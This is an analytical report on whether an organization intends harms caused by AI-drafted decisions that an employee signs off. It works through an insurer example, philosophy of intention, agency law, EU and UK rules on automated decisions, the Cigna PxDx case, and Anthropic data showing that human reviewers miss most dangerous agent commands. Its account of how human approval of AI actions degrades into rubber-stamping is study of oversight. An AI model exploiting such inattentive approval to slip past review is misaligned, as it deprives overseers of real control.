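# Human approval of AI-generated decisions and what the organization intended

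## The question and a running case

Many organizations now use AI systems to draft decisions that a person then approves or rejects. A bank's system may recommend refusing a loan, or an insurer's may recommend a new way of screening claims, but the recommendation takes effect only if an employee with the right authority approves it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes machine outputs as gaining authority through an organization's rules, without the system itself holding authority as a manager does. If an approved decision has a harmful consequence that the employee expected but did not plan, did the organization intend that consequence because she approved the decision? The question belongs partly to the philosophy of action, partly to the theory of how organizations can have aims, and partly to agency law, which governs one party's acting on behalf of another.

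### One summary, two plans

An insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. Its AI system proposes a rule for screening them, and the officer in charge of claims receives a one-line summary: "saves €400,000 a month; 400 valid claims in 10,000 will be refused". She could stop the rule, but she signs it and it takes effect.

Two quite different plans fit that line. Under Plan A, the insurer spends €40 less on handling each claim, which accounts for the whole saving. It also refuses valid claims from 400 people and withholds €1,000 from each, but it pays that money into a compensation fund, so it gains nothing from the refusals. Under Plan B, handling costs stay the same, and the whole saving comes from the €1,000 the insurer keeps from each of the 400 people.

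| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on handling | 10,000 × €40 = €400,000 | nothing |
| Withheld from valid claimants | 400 × €1,000 = €400,000, paid into the fund | 400 × €1,000 = €400,000, kept by the insurer |
| Monthly saving | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Monthly saving if the insurer paid all 400 | €400,000 | nothing |

The last row shows the difference between the plans. If an engineer fixed the rule so that it caught no valid claims, Plan A would still save the same amount, but Plan B would save nothing. The officer cannot tell from the summary which plan she is signing.

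Nobody has to be careless to produce a summary like this. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarizes it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves it. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, yet the assumptions and dependencies behind the recommendation may be lost. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". The account is theoretical, and Hill does not measure how often the loss occurs, but it fits the insurer's summary well. Both figures are correct, but the summary omits whether the saving depends on the refusals. According to Hill, a short summary can keep everything that matters. Here, the words "all of it from handling costs" would have been enough to identify Plan A.

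Each plan also has a version in which the officer signs without opening the summary. That makes four versions: Plan A read, Plan A unread, Plan B read and Plan B unread. The officer's authority, the signature and the 400 refusals are the same in all four. The two officers who read the summary have the same information and may well have the same hopes, although they sign different plans. The two who do not read it know only that they are signing something the system proposed.

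An officer who signs without reading is rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without weighing its merits. An officer who reads both figures can still rubber-stamp by signing out of habit. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) relays a warning that people may rubber-stamp a decision prepared by an algorithm because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. In the two versions of the case where the officer reads the summary, she also understands it and thinks about it before she signs.

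### Four acts that go by the name of approval

In this report, "sign-off" means any act by which a person with the authority to stop a proposal lets it take effect. In ordinary speech, "approval" covers at least four such acts, which differ in when the approver acts and how much she is likely to know.

She may give standing authority. Suppose that in January the officer authorizes the system to adopt any screening rule that saves at least €100,000 a month, and that in March the new rule takes effect without anyone looking at it. She has agreed to a type of decision without considering this one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, recognizes both kinds of agreement. A principal (the party an agent acts for) may consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duties to it. The consent may cover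 a specific act, or acts of a specified type that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes decisions that stay within "preauthorized envelopes", and lists as a question for future research which decisions belong inside them and which need a human's approval.

The running case involves prior approval, meaning that the officer signs off a particular proposal before anyone carries it out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) places this arrangement fourth on a five-level scale, on which AI agents at higher levels operate with less user involvement. The paper calls the user at this level an "approver". The agent plans and works alone, and consults her only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs her consent. In the paper's example, the agent has already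 chosen the format of a report and asks her only to confirm it, whereas an agent one level down might have asked what she wanted from the report. The user can also specify at the outset which actions will require her approval, so one system often combines standing authority with prior approval.

Organizations can move from one to the other quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and that in August 2026 the company made a mode that skips most of this manual review the default on several of its plans. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that manual review can become habitual. It also acknowledges that most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, in which case careful users would approve nearly all of them too. The rate alone does not show how many requests were approved without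 real review.

The European Central Bank uses approval by silence for decisions about the banks it supervises. As the ECB's *Decision-making* page explains, a Supervisory Board prepares a draft, and if the Governing Council does not object within a set period, the decision is "deemed adopted". If the Council objects, the Board prepares a new draft. The ECB also uses standing authority, under which delegates make some decisions using criteria fixed in advance. Decisions that fail those criteria go back to the non-objection procedure. The rules give silence a definite effect, but it is poor evidence of what any Council member thought of the draft, or whether they read it. Silence is even weaker evidence at the highest level of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe, where the user is an "observer" who can watch the agent's activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency switch that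 shuts everything down. She cannot object to individual steps, so leaving the switch alone does little to show that she approved of any particular one.

Ratification comes after the act. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, who served as Reporter for the Restatement, describes it as a principal's expression of assent to be bound by something her agent has already done without authority. If it is effective, it binds her as though the agent had had authority all along. In the insurer's case, the system might have begun applying the rule because of a configuration error, and the officer might have learned of it a month later and decided to keep it. By then the insurer has already refused 400 valid claims. The officer's intention when she ratifies cannot have guided those refusals, though it can guide the next month's.

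### Intending, foreseeing and endorsing

A person intends an outcome when she aims at it, either as an end or as a means to an end. An outcome is a foreseen side effect when she expects it to follow from what she does but does not aim at it. A driver who takes the motorway to arrive early, knowing she will burn more fuel, intends both to arrive early and to take the motorway. The extra fuel is a foreseen side effect. It is still part of the package, which is everything a person accepts by choosing an option, including the consequences she expects. Theories of intention differ on whether accepting a package ever amounts to intending the things in it.

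The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. An example that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggests that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. A man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He discovers that the water contains poison, and he goes on pumping. On the Encyclopedia's account, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. The example counts against what Michael Bratman labelled "the Simple View", that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it, but philosophers still dispute that view. For the insurer, this means that "she refused the 400 intentionally" and "she intended to refuse the 400" are separate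 claims, and establishing one could still leave the other to be argued for.

Endorsement is the attitude by which a person makes a motive, a decision or an outcome her own. Endorsement and intention can each occur without the other. A smoker who lights a cigarette intends to smoke it but may wish he had no desire to. A citizen may endorse a court ruling that she did nothing to bring about. The officer may endorse the decision to adopt the rule without endorsing its basis, meaning the system's reasons for proposing it. If the basis in Plan B is that keeping money from valid claimants raises €400,000, she has never seen it, even in the version of the case where she reads everything sent to her.

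The question is about the insurer rather than the officer discussed so far. A group agent is an organization that has aims and beliefs of its own and acts on them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an intentional agent of any kind. The entity must have states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that encode how it would like things to be (its goals), and the ability to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. An insurer seems to meet these conditions. It keeps records and forecasts of claims, has targets for profit and reserves, and sets premiums and pays or refuses claims accordingly. List's argument that organizations can literally be agents starts from social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and if they can't explain it otherwise, there is provisional reason to think that firms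 really are agents.

Not every collection of people is a group agent. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not, and List thinks workers who go on strike together are not either, because cooperation alone leaves the agency with the individuals. An organization can still be a group agent when its members disagree. Calling the insurer a group agent means only that it can have intentions. It doesn't settle whether the insurer had this particular intention or whether it can bear blame. List thinks organizations can sometimes be responsible in their own right, and notes that Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have argued against holding either robots or collectives morally responsible.

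### What turns on the answer

The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that moral evaluation of actions is mainly concerned with intentional ones. Among the exceptions, it gives the drunk driver whom people rightly blame for accidentally injuring someone. A finding that the insurer did not intend the refusals would therefore change the kind of blame that fits, and perhaps the amount, without clearing anyone.

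Legal fault can also depend on a state of mind, though not always on intention in the philosopher's sense. The model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*, from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, holds a person who ratifies another's acts liable for them if she made "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve" them with full knowledge of the relevant events. She could meet that test, which concerns what she knew and decided, without having aimed at the harm.

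Intention also matters for prediction. List reports Daniel Dennett's proposal that a thing counts as an intentional system if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps predict what it will do. Suppose the engineer offers the insurer the repair that would stop the 400 refusals. If the insurer aims at the refusals, we would expect it to turn the repair down, or to accept it and try to make up the money in a similar way. If the refusals are a side effect it would rather avoid, we would expect it to accept. An outside observer may learn more from how the insurer responds than from the signature.

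### The order of the determinations

The best way to judge a case like the insurer's is to settle several points in order, because the later ones build on the earlier ones.

1. What did the approver see, and what did her signature change? Her knowledge limits what she can have intended, and a signature that altered nothing may be weak evidence of anything.
2. Did she intend the refusals or only foresee them? Plan B read is the awkward version, since there the refusals produce the saving she wants and she does not know it.
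3. Did she make the refusals her own by approving them? She might have endorsed an outcome that she did not intend.
4. Does her attitude count as the insurer's? An officer acts for her employer, but not everything she thinks or wants while doing so belongs to the employer, and theories of organizational intention disagree about what makes the connection.
5. Can the insurer intend what no human in it intended? In Plan B unread, the rule makes its money by refusing valid claims, and the person who put it into force did not even know that there would be refusals. Some theorists would look for an institutional intention here, one that an organization has because its procedures produced it, whatever its members intend.

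We can then test the answers against the law of ratification, which DeMott calls useful in practice and somewhat ragged as theory, and against experiments on how people judge those who approve a harmful plan. Even if neither the officer nor the insurer intended the refusals, the insurer is still turning away 400 valid claims a month, and the question of who should answer for them remains open.

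## What the approver saw and what the signature did

To judge the officer's sign-off, we need to know what she expected when she signed and whether her signature made any difference.

### What counts as foreseeing the refusals

The officer who reads the summary learns that the rule will refuse 400 valid claims in 10,000, but not who made them. If one of them is Ms Keller's, the officer foresaw that the rule would refuse some valid claims, but not that Keller's would be among them. For most purposes that general expectation is enough. Someone who poisons one jar on a supermarket shelf foresees a poisoning even though he doesn't know who will buy the jar. The officer's ignorance of the names would matter only if Keller claimed that the insurer had singled her out.

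Cigna, a large American health insurer, once made a general forecast of this kind, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum. In 2014 Cigna was considering whether its PxDx review system should flag a certain nerve test for automatic refusal. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million. Cigna also acknowledged that the refusals would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

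Anyone who read that presentation foresaw thousands of refusals without knowing a single patient's name. The doctor who developed PxDx told ProPublica that its purpose was to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful, so a reader could have expected the refusals and still believed that each was justified. The insurer's officer has no such belief, because the 400 claims are valid according to her summary.

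She might also know something without thinking of it. Suppose an engineer told her in May that screening rules of this type tend to refuse valid claims with handwritten invoices, and in June she signed a new rule without recalling the conversation. Philosophers would call her knowledge dispositional (she could have produced it if asked) rather than occurrent (present to her mind at the time). Dispositional knowledge is often enough for foresight. The driver on the motorway knows that she is burning fuel even while she thinks about something else. But dispositional knowledge is much weaker evidence that the officer chose the rule because of the refusals, since people normally have to think of a means at some point to choose it. One test of whether she had this knowledge is how she would have answered if a colleague had asked her about handwritten invoices just before she signed. If she would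 have needed to look it up or work it out, she could have foreseen the refusals but did not.

An officer who never opens the summary may be busy, or she may leave it closed because last month's summary reported refusals and she wants to be able to say she didn't know. In the second case, American law sometimes treats her as though she had known. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court gave two conditions for this "willful blindness": the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. An officer who didn't suspect any refusals doesn't meet the first condition, however careless she was. Leaving one document unread is weak evidence of the second. The evidence would be stronger if she had read every other summary that week or asked her staff to leave out the refusal figures.

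### Displaying a warning and noticing it

If the insurer's records show that the summary was on the officer's screen, they establish only that she could have read it. In a study of its coding agent published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people approve a dangerous command displayed to them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who approved or rejected the agent's requests in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, and the other 910 approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

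Performance also got worse with repetition. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had handled 50 or more requests. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system proposes, though boredom would produce the same decline. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses the term "approval fatigue" for this kind of decline.

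The study has weaknesses. Anthropic published it in support of a product that replaces most manual review, and the testers had little to lose from a bad command because they were not working on their own projects. Some may have noticed the danger and not cared. That possibility matters for the officer too, because no one can tell from an approval alone whether the approver missed a harm or noticed it and didn't care.

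Figures from ordinary use suggest that reviewers' responses depend a lot on what they are asked to approve. Users approve nearly all of the agent's individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are evidently able to refuse. Plans may be wrong more often than individual requests, or users may find it easier to see that a plan differs from what they wanted. The insurer's officer is reviewing something closer to a plan, which is a reason to expect more of her, but the one-line summary she sees omits the part that would let her compare it with her own aims.

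Some users stop giving individual approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent proceed without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. Anthropic also found that 43% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that in practice allow almost any command. In those sessions, the only decision to interpret may be the user's earlier choice to stop being asked about each command.

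### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that procedure. If it is not, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the refusal. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 in the first two months of the year. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

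A doctor signing one of these batches knows that her signature refuses payment. If former employees are right that the doctors did not open patient files, she cannot know whether a particular patient needed the test. One of the refusals went to Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, who had taken a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. About seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The doctor who signed the first refusal foresaw that he would not be paid, but the available evidence gives no reason to think she foresaw that the refusal would be an error.

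In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarizes its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approved a refusal, and that PxDx was designed to speed up the approval of covered care. Cigna's account does not mention the patient's medical records, but if it is accurate, the doctors did judge whether the claim fitted the policy.

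### Whether a refusal would have changed anything

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to intervene, a human overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The officer's formal authority to stop the rule is therefore not enough. She also needs time to find the problem, and her refusal has to stand.

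An employer can leave doctors the authority to review cases without giving them enough time to do it. Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed a target of four minutes for deciding a prior authorization (a request for approval before treatment), according to a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, an American physicians' organization. One doctor recalled medical directors telling her that they could not do the cases properly in that time. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Doctors could still open files, but one who opened every file would have fallen far behind, because 121,000 claims at five minutes each would take about 10,000 hours.

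A refusal might also achieve nothing, for example if the insurer sends any rule the officer rejects to a colleague who signs everything, or puts it into effect after 30 days whatever she says. The 400 claimants would then lose their money whether or not she signed. This makes her signature weaker evidence that she wanted the rule, since she may have signed because resistance seemed pointless, but it does not show that she was unwilling. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He stays gladly, and would have stayed even if the door had been open. An officer may likewise welcome a rule she could not have stopped, but we would need evidence other than her signature to know.

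In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. As the approver, he had plenty of control over the result but could not have read all of it. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun, and that he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes parallel AI agents rewriting 535,496 lines in about two days, with two adversarial reviews of every change, followed by about 12 hours spent fixing some 1,600 errors that kept the new code from compiling.

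The port took 11 days, and the change that Sumner had to approve added more than a million lines. To read them all in 11 eight-hour days, he would have had to read more than three lines a second. In the passages that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says he instead spent most of that time monitoring the agents' workflows, reading their outputs and changing the instructions when he found problems. He judged the result partly by a test suite with a million assertions. He had expected the attempt to fail, and decided to merge the new code into Bun only after a high proportion of the tests passed.

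Sumner's approval mattered, and he based it on evidence, but we can learn very little from it about any particular line. If one of those lines later deletes a user's file, we could say at most that he foresaw that a change of this size would contain bugs. The officer might be in the same position if she had tested the screening rule on last year's claims instead of reading its code. She could then foresee 400 refusals without understanding how the rule picks them.

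### What a missing override can prove

Usually nobody can observe what an approver noticed, but an organization can count how often she overrides a proposal. Suppose the officer has reviewed 500 proposals, of which 4% were faulty, and that she catches half the faults and never rejects a sound proposal. There were 20 faulty proposals, so we should expect ten overrides. Her chance of overriding any one proposal is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, so her chance of overriding none of the 500 is 0.98^500, or about one in 24,000. If she has never overridden anything, we can reject the idea that she catches half the faults, provided the other assumptions hold.

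A catch rate of 50% is generous compared with the figures for Anthropic's testers. If we use their figures instead and keep the 500 proposals and the 4% fault rate, the result changes a great deal.

| Share of faults she catches | Expected overrides | Chance of no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.00004 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | 1 | 0.37 |

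An officer who pays as little attention as a tired tester would therefore have an unbroken record of approvals more than a third of the time. Such a record makes it very unlikely that the officer reviewed the decisions carefully, but it barely helps distinguish poor review from no review.

The calculation also depends on the fault rate, which the insurer may not know. If only 0.4% of the proposals were faulty, an officer who catches half the faults would make one override on average, and the chance of none would again be about 0.37. The calculation also assumes that she catches or misses each fault independently. If all 20 faults came from the same mistake in the AI system, she might catch all of them or none, and the chance of no overrides could be as high as one half. She may also influence decisions without overriding any. Engineers who know what she rejects may stop sending her such proposals,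 and she may settle problems by phone before anyone submits the proposal.

Override counts have a more serious limit as evidence of intention, because an officer who never looks and an officer who sees every fault and lets it through both produce zero overrides. The first may not have foreseen the harm, while the second foresaw and accepted it, and may even have wanted it. A healthy number of overrides wouldn't show that an officer read the proposal now in dispute either, since she might have been careful all year and signed this one without reading it. The insurer could learn more by slipping proposals with known faults into her queue, as Anthropic's study did with its testers, and asking her afterwards about those she approved.

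### When the law says that a person decided

Courts and legislatures have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, addressed this question for Cigna's PxDx algorithm. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to determine whether care was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed physician or a competent health care professional to refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. The court found that, on the facts alleged, the algorithm was refusing the requests, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee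 it.

"On the facts alleged" means that the court assumed the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, as courts do at that stage. Cigna contests those claims and, in its formal answer to the complaint, even denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). The court dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits, but allowed claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue for some of the plaintiffs. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and witnesses were still giving evidence before trial. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of a class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. The court had not yet determined how much the doctors reviewed.

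Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that legislation authorizes and for explicit consent. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an employee's signature takes a decision outside the Article only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and her oversight is more than a token gesture.

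The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Who decided therefore depends on how much the later human step relies on the machine's output, not just on whether there was such a step. The judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another, and it is less clear how its reasoning applies when the system and the signer belong to the same insurer.

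In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, though its draft keeps the word "solely". The United Kingdom has already replaced its own version. The new rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect in February 2026. Under them, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

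Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Compliance would be useful evidence that an overseer had the means to refuse a proposal, but she might still have approved it without reading it.

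The insurer's officer approves the rule, and the rule then refuses Keller's claim without anyone looking at it. By these tests, the refusal may well be solely automated under Article 22, even if the officer read the whole summary, understood it and had every opportunity to say no. Article 22 concerns whether a human took part in the decision about Keller. The officer may have taken no part in that decision and still have put the rule into force knowing that it would refuse 400 people with valid claims.

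## Whether the approver intended the outcome or only foresaw it

The officer who reads the summary expects 400 refusals. Whether she also intends them depends on how they figure in her thinking and in what she is prepared to do.

### What intending an outcome involves

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as parts of plans. People settle on plans to organize what they do later, so an intention affects a person's later thinking in ways that an expectation does not. Someone who intends to be at the airport by nine has to work out how to get there and turn down conflicting plans, such as a breakfast across town at half past eight. She also adjusts what she does to make sure she arrives, so if her taxi gets stuck in traffic, she gets out and takes the train.

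Bratman illustrates the difference between intending and expecting with two bombers who both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and intends to kill the children, because their deaths will terrorize the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the raid will also kill the children in the school next to it. He expects their deaths but does not intend them, though he has worried about them a lot and concluded that destroying the plant is worth it.

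Terror Bomber shows all three features of intention. He has to choose an hour when the children will be in class. He can't agree to drop leaflets telling the neighbourhood to leave. If he learns on the way that the school has moved, he changes course. Strategic Bomber doesn't need to know the school's timetable, could agree to the leaflets, and would bomb the plant wherever the school was.

If each of the insurer's plans had an engineer who understood it completely, only Plan B's engineer would intend the refusals. Plan A's engineer wants to spend less on handling claims. She doesn't have to find valid claims to refuse, and she can welcome a repair that stops the refusals. If the rule refuses only 350 valid claims one month, it still saves €400,000, so she has nothing to correct. Plan B's engineer has to find claims to refuse that the insurer would otherwise pay. He can't also introduce a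 quick appeals process that pays all 400 claimants in full, because that would eliminate the saving. If refusals fall to 350, the saving falls to €350,000, and he has a reason to tighten the rule. The officer's case is harder because she knows less than either engineer.

### Doing intentionally what one does not intend

Although Strategic Bomber does not intend to kill the children, Bratman does not deny that the bomber kills them intentionally. Bratman had already argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it.

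His main example is a skilled player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game the player guides a missile towards a target, and he wins a reward for hitting either one. He knows he cannot hit both, because the machines shut down if he is about to. But each game is difficult, so it is reasonable to play both to improve his chances of hitting one of the targets. He hits target 1 in just the way he was trying to, and it seems clear that he hits it intentionally.

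If this meant that he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying equally hard to hit each. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, which is irrational, but he was not being irrational. Bratman concludes that the player hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it. The player intended something weaker, perhaps to try to hit each target.

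Bratman then extends this to side effects. A runner intends to run a marathon and expects to wear down her shoes. She doesn't think about how to wear them down, or check during the race that it is happening, so she doesn't intend that effect. But if the shoes are a family heirloom and she notices as she runs that she is ruining them, Bratman thinks we would say she wears them down intentionally, even though she intends only to run the race.

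His explanation is that we use the two ideas for different purposes. We describe a person's intentions to explain how she reasons and what she does. We call her actions intentional partly to identify what we can hold her responsible for, and she cannot escape responsibility for bad consequences she foresaw by saying she did not want them. Jeremy Bentham called such consequences "obliquely" intentional, a term lawyers still use. Joshua Knobe's experiments about a company chairman suggest that many people call harmful side effects intentional.

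On this account, if the officer notices the figure of 400 and cares about it, she refuses the claims intentionally under either plan. The account is less clear about an officer who reads the figure but is completely indifferent to it, because Bratman does not say whether a person has to care about a side effect to bring it about intentionally.

### Would the plan fail without the refusals?

Another way to find out what someone intends is to ask whether she would still have acted if she had not expected the outcome. Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* takes from Anscombe the idea that a person's intentions depend on which of her beliefs explain what she does. Both bombers believe that they will kill civilians, but only Terror Bomber acts on that belief. Bennett therefore asks whether each bomber would have been less likely to go through with the raid if he had believed that no civilians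 would die.

The answer depends on which other beliefs we change. If we change only the belief about deaths, Terror Bomber still believes that his raid will lower morale, and both men go ahead. If we also change everything each man would infer from the absence of deaths, both call off their raids. Strategic Bomber thinks that any raid that destroys the plant will kill civilians, so he infers from the absence of deaths that the plant will survive. Bennett's solution is to change the belief about deaths and the beliefs about what the deaths would cause, but no others. Terror Bomber then no longer expects morale to fall, so he calls off his raid, while Strategic Bomber still expects the bombs to destroy the plant and goes ahead.

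This is the version of the test that distinguishes Plan A from Plan B when we suppose the insurer pays all 400 claimants. We remove the refusals and their effects but leave the handling costs unchanged.

Bennett accepts that the test picks out a real difference in intention, but he doubts that the difference matters morally. Some of his reasons also show that a person's feelings about an outcome tell us little about whether they intended it. Both bombers will be glad to hear that many civilians have died, Strategic Bomber because the deaths are evidence that he hit the plant. Both may also be sorry, since Terror Bomber too would rather lower morale without killing anyone. Similarly, an officer who is relieved to see 400 refusals in the first month's figures may just be relieved that the rule is running, and one who is sorry about them may still be relying on them. Bumpus (2000), in *Aiming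 and Intending*, notes that Bennett later gave up the counterfactual question as a definition of intending something as a means, but kept it as the best hope of separating the two bombers.

Many decisions have more than one aim, and Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, offers a version of the test that allows for this. She asks whether the absence of the outcome would give the agent some reason not to act, or to do something else instead, even if other reasons outweighed it. Suppose Plan C saves €300,000 on handling and another €100,000 by refusing 100 valid claims of €1,000 each. An executive who knows this might adopt the plan even if it refused no valid claims, because it would still save €300,000. But the missing €100,000 would give him some reason to look for another rule. On Kamm's version, he therefore intends the refusals as well as the cut in handling costs.

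Kamm also argues that the test can find an intention where there is none. In her example, a raid destroys a military facility and kills civilians nearby, and the community is too busy grieving to rebuild quickly. If nobody were going to die, the bombers would call off the raid, because people would rebuild at once. The test therefore implies that the bombers intend the deaths. Kamm thinks they bomb the facility because the deaths will occur, but not in order to cause them. To tell the difference, she imagines that the bombers learn after the raid that all the civilians survived. If they had intended the deaths, they would take further action to kill the civilians, provided it was easy, safe and undetectable.

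Plan A could have a similar feature. Perhaps fraudsters would soon learn to get around the rule if it never refused a valid claim, because the mistaken refusals help to hide the pattern it detects. The saving on handling would then depend on the refusals. Suppose the officer knows this, and in the first month the rule refuses no valid claims. If she would not quietly have her staff refuse 400 valid claims by hand, Kamm would say that the refusals were a condition of her signing but not one of her aims. The extra test is not conclusive, because someone who had been relying on the refusals might still hesitate to order them herself, since she could no longer avoid noticing what she was doing.

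Outsiders rarely know an organization's reasons, but Kamm suggests looking at records of how it made its decisions. If the minutes of a meeting list "hardly any valid claims refused" as an argument against a rule, that is strong evidence that someone at the meeting wanted refusals. A series of choices can also reveal the organization's reasons, for example if the insurer repeatedly passes over rules that would cut handling costs by just as much while refusing fewer valid claims.

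### Describing the aim more narrowly

Someone who fully understands Plan B may still describe his aim narrowly enough to deny that he intends the refusals. Bennett argued that Terror Bomber only needs the civilians to appear dead until the enemy surrenders. Terror Bomber might therefore say that he does not intend their deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some outcomes seem too close to a person's aim for her to deny intending them, but it is hard to say what makes them close enough.

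Roughley's *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* discusses whether a doctor who saves a woman's life by crushing the skull of a foetus trapped in the birth canal intends to kill the foetus or only to crush its skull. The fact that crushing the skull causes the death is not enough to show that he intends it. A doctor who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb also causes the death of the foetus, and people who rely on the distinction between intending and foreseeing want to say that this doctor does not intend it. Looking for a connection in meaning does not help either, because it is not very plausible that crushing a skull entails killing.

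The engineer behind Plan B could similarly say that he wanted to refuse claims the insurer would otherwise have paid, and didn't care whether they were valid. In a narrow sense he is right, because keeping €1,000 from a fraudster who would otherwise have been paid would have been just as useful to him. But the insurer pays claims it finds to be valid, so those are the claims he has to find. If the rule caught only invalid claims that the insurer already refuses, it would save nothing and he would have to change it. In practice, he is searching for valid claims and adjusting the rule to catch them.

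The same reply works against Terror Bomber as long as he can only make the children appear dead by killing them, since he then has to work out how to kill them. The case of the doctor with the trapped foetus remains difficult. But the reply is enough for most disputes about an organization's plans, where someone can usually ask whether a less harmful version was available and how people responded to it.

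### The package problem

*Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (Rozeboom 2015) shows that three claims that each seem plausible cannot all be true. These claims make it seem that an officer who signs, because she accepts the whole package, decided on both the saving and the refusals and so intended both, even under Plan A.

- **Rational side effects:** a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect of her action without intending it.
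- **Holistic decisions:** if a fully rational person considers an important side effect when deciding on an action, she decides to bring about the side effect too.
- **Decision to intention:** a person intends whatever she decides to do.

An officer weighs the 400 refusals before she signs Plan A. If decisions are holistic, she decides to refuse the 400 as well as to cut handling costs. If people intend whatever they decide to do, she intends to refuse them. But the refusals are an important side effect, and she should be able to be fully rational without intending them. These three claims can't all be true. Rejecting the third would mean that Strategic Bomber could avoid intending the children's deaths only by being irrational, so most of the debate is about the first two.

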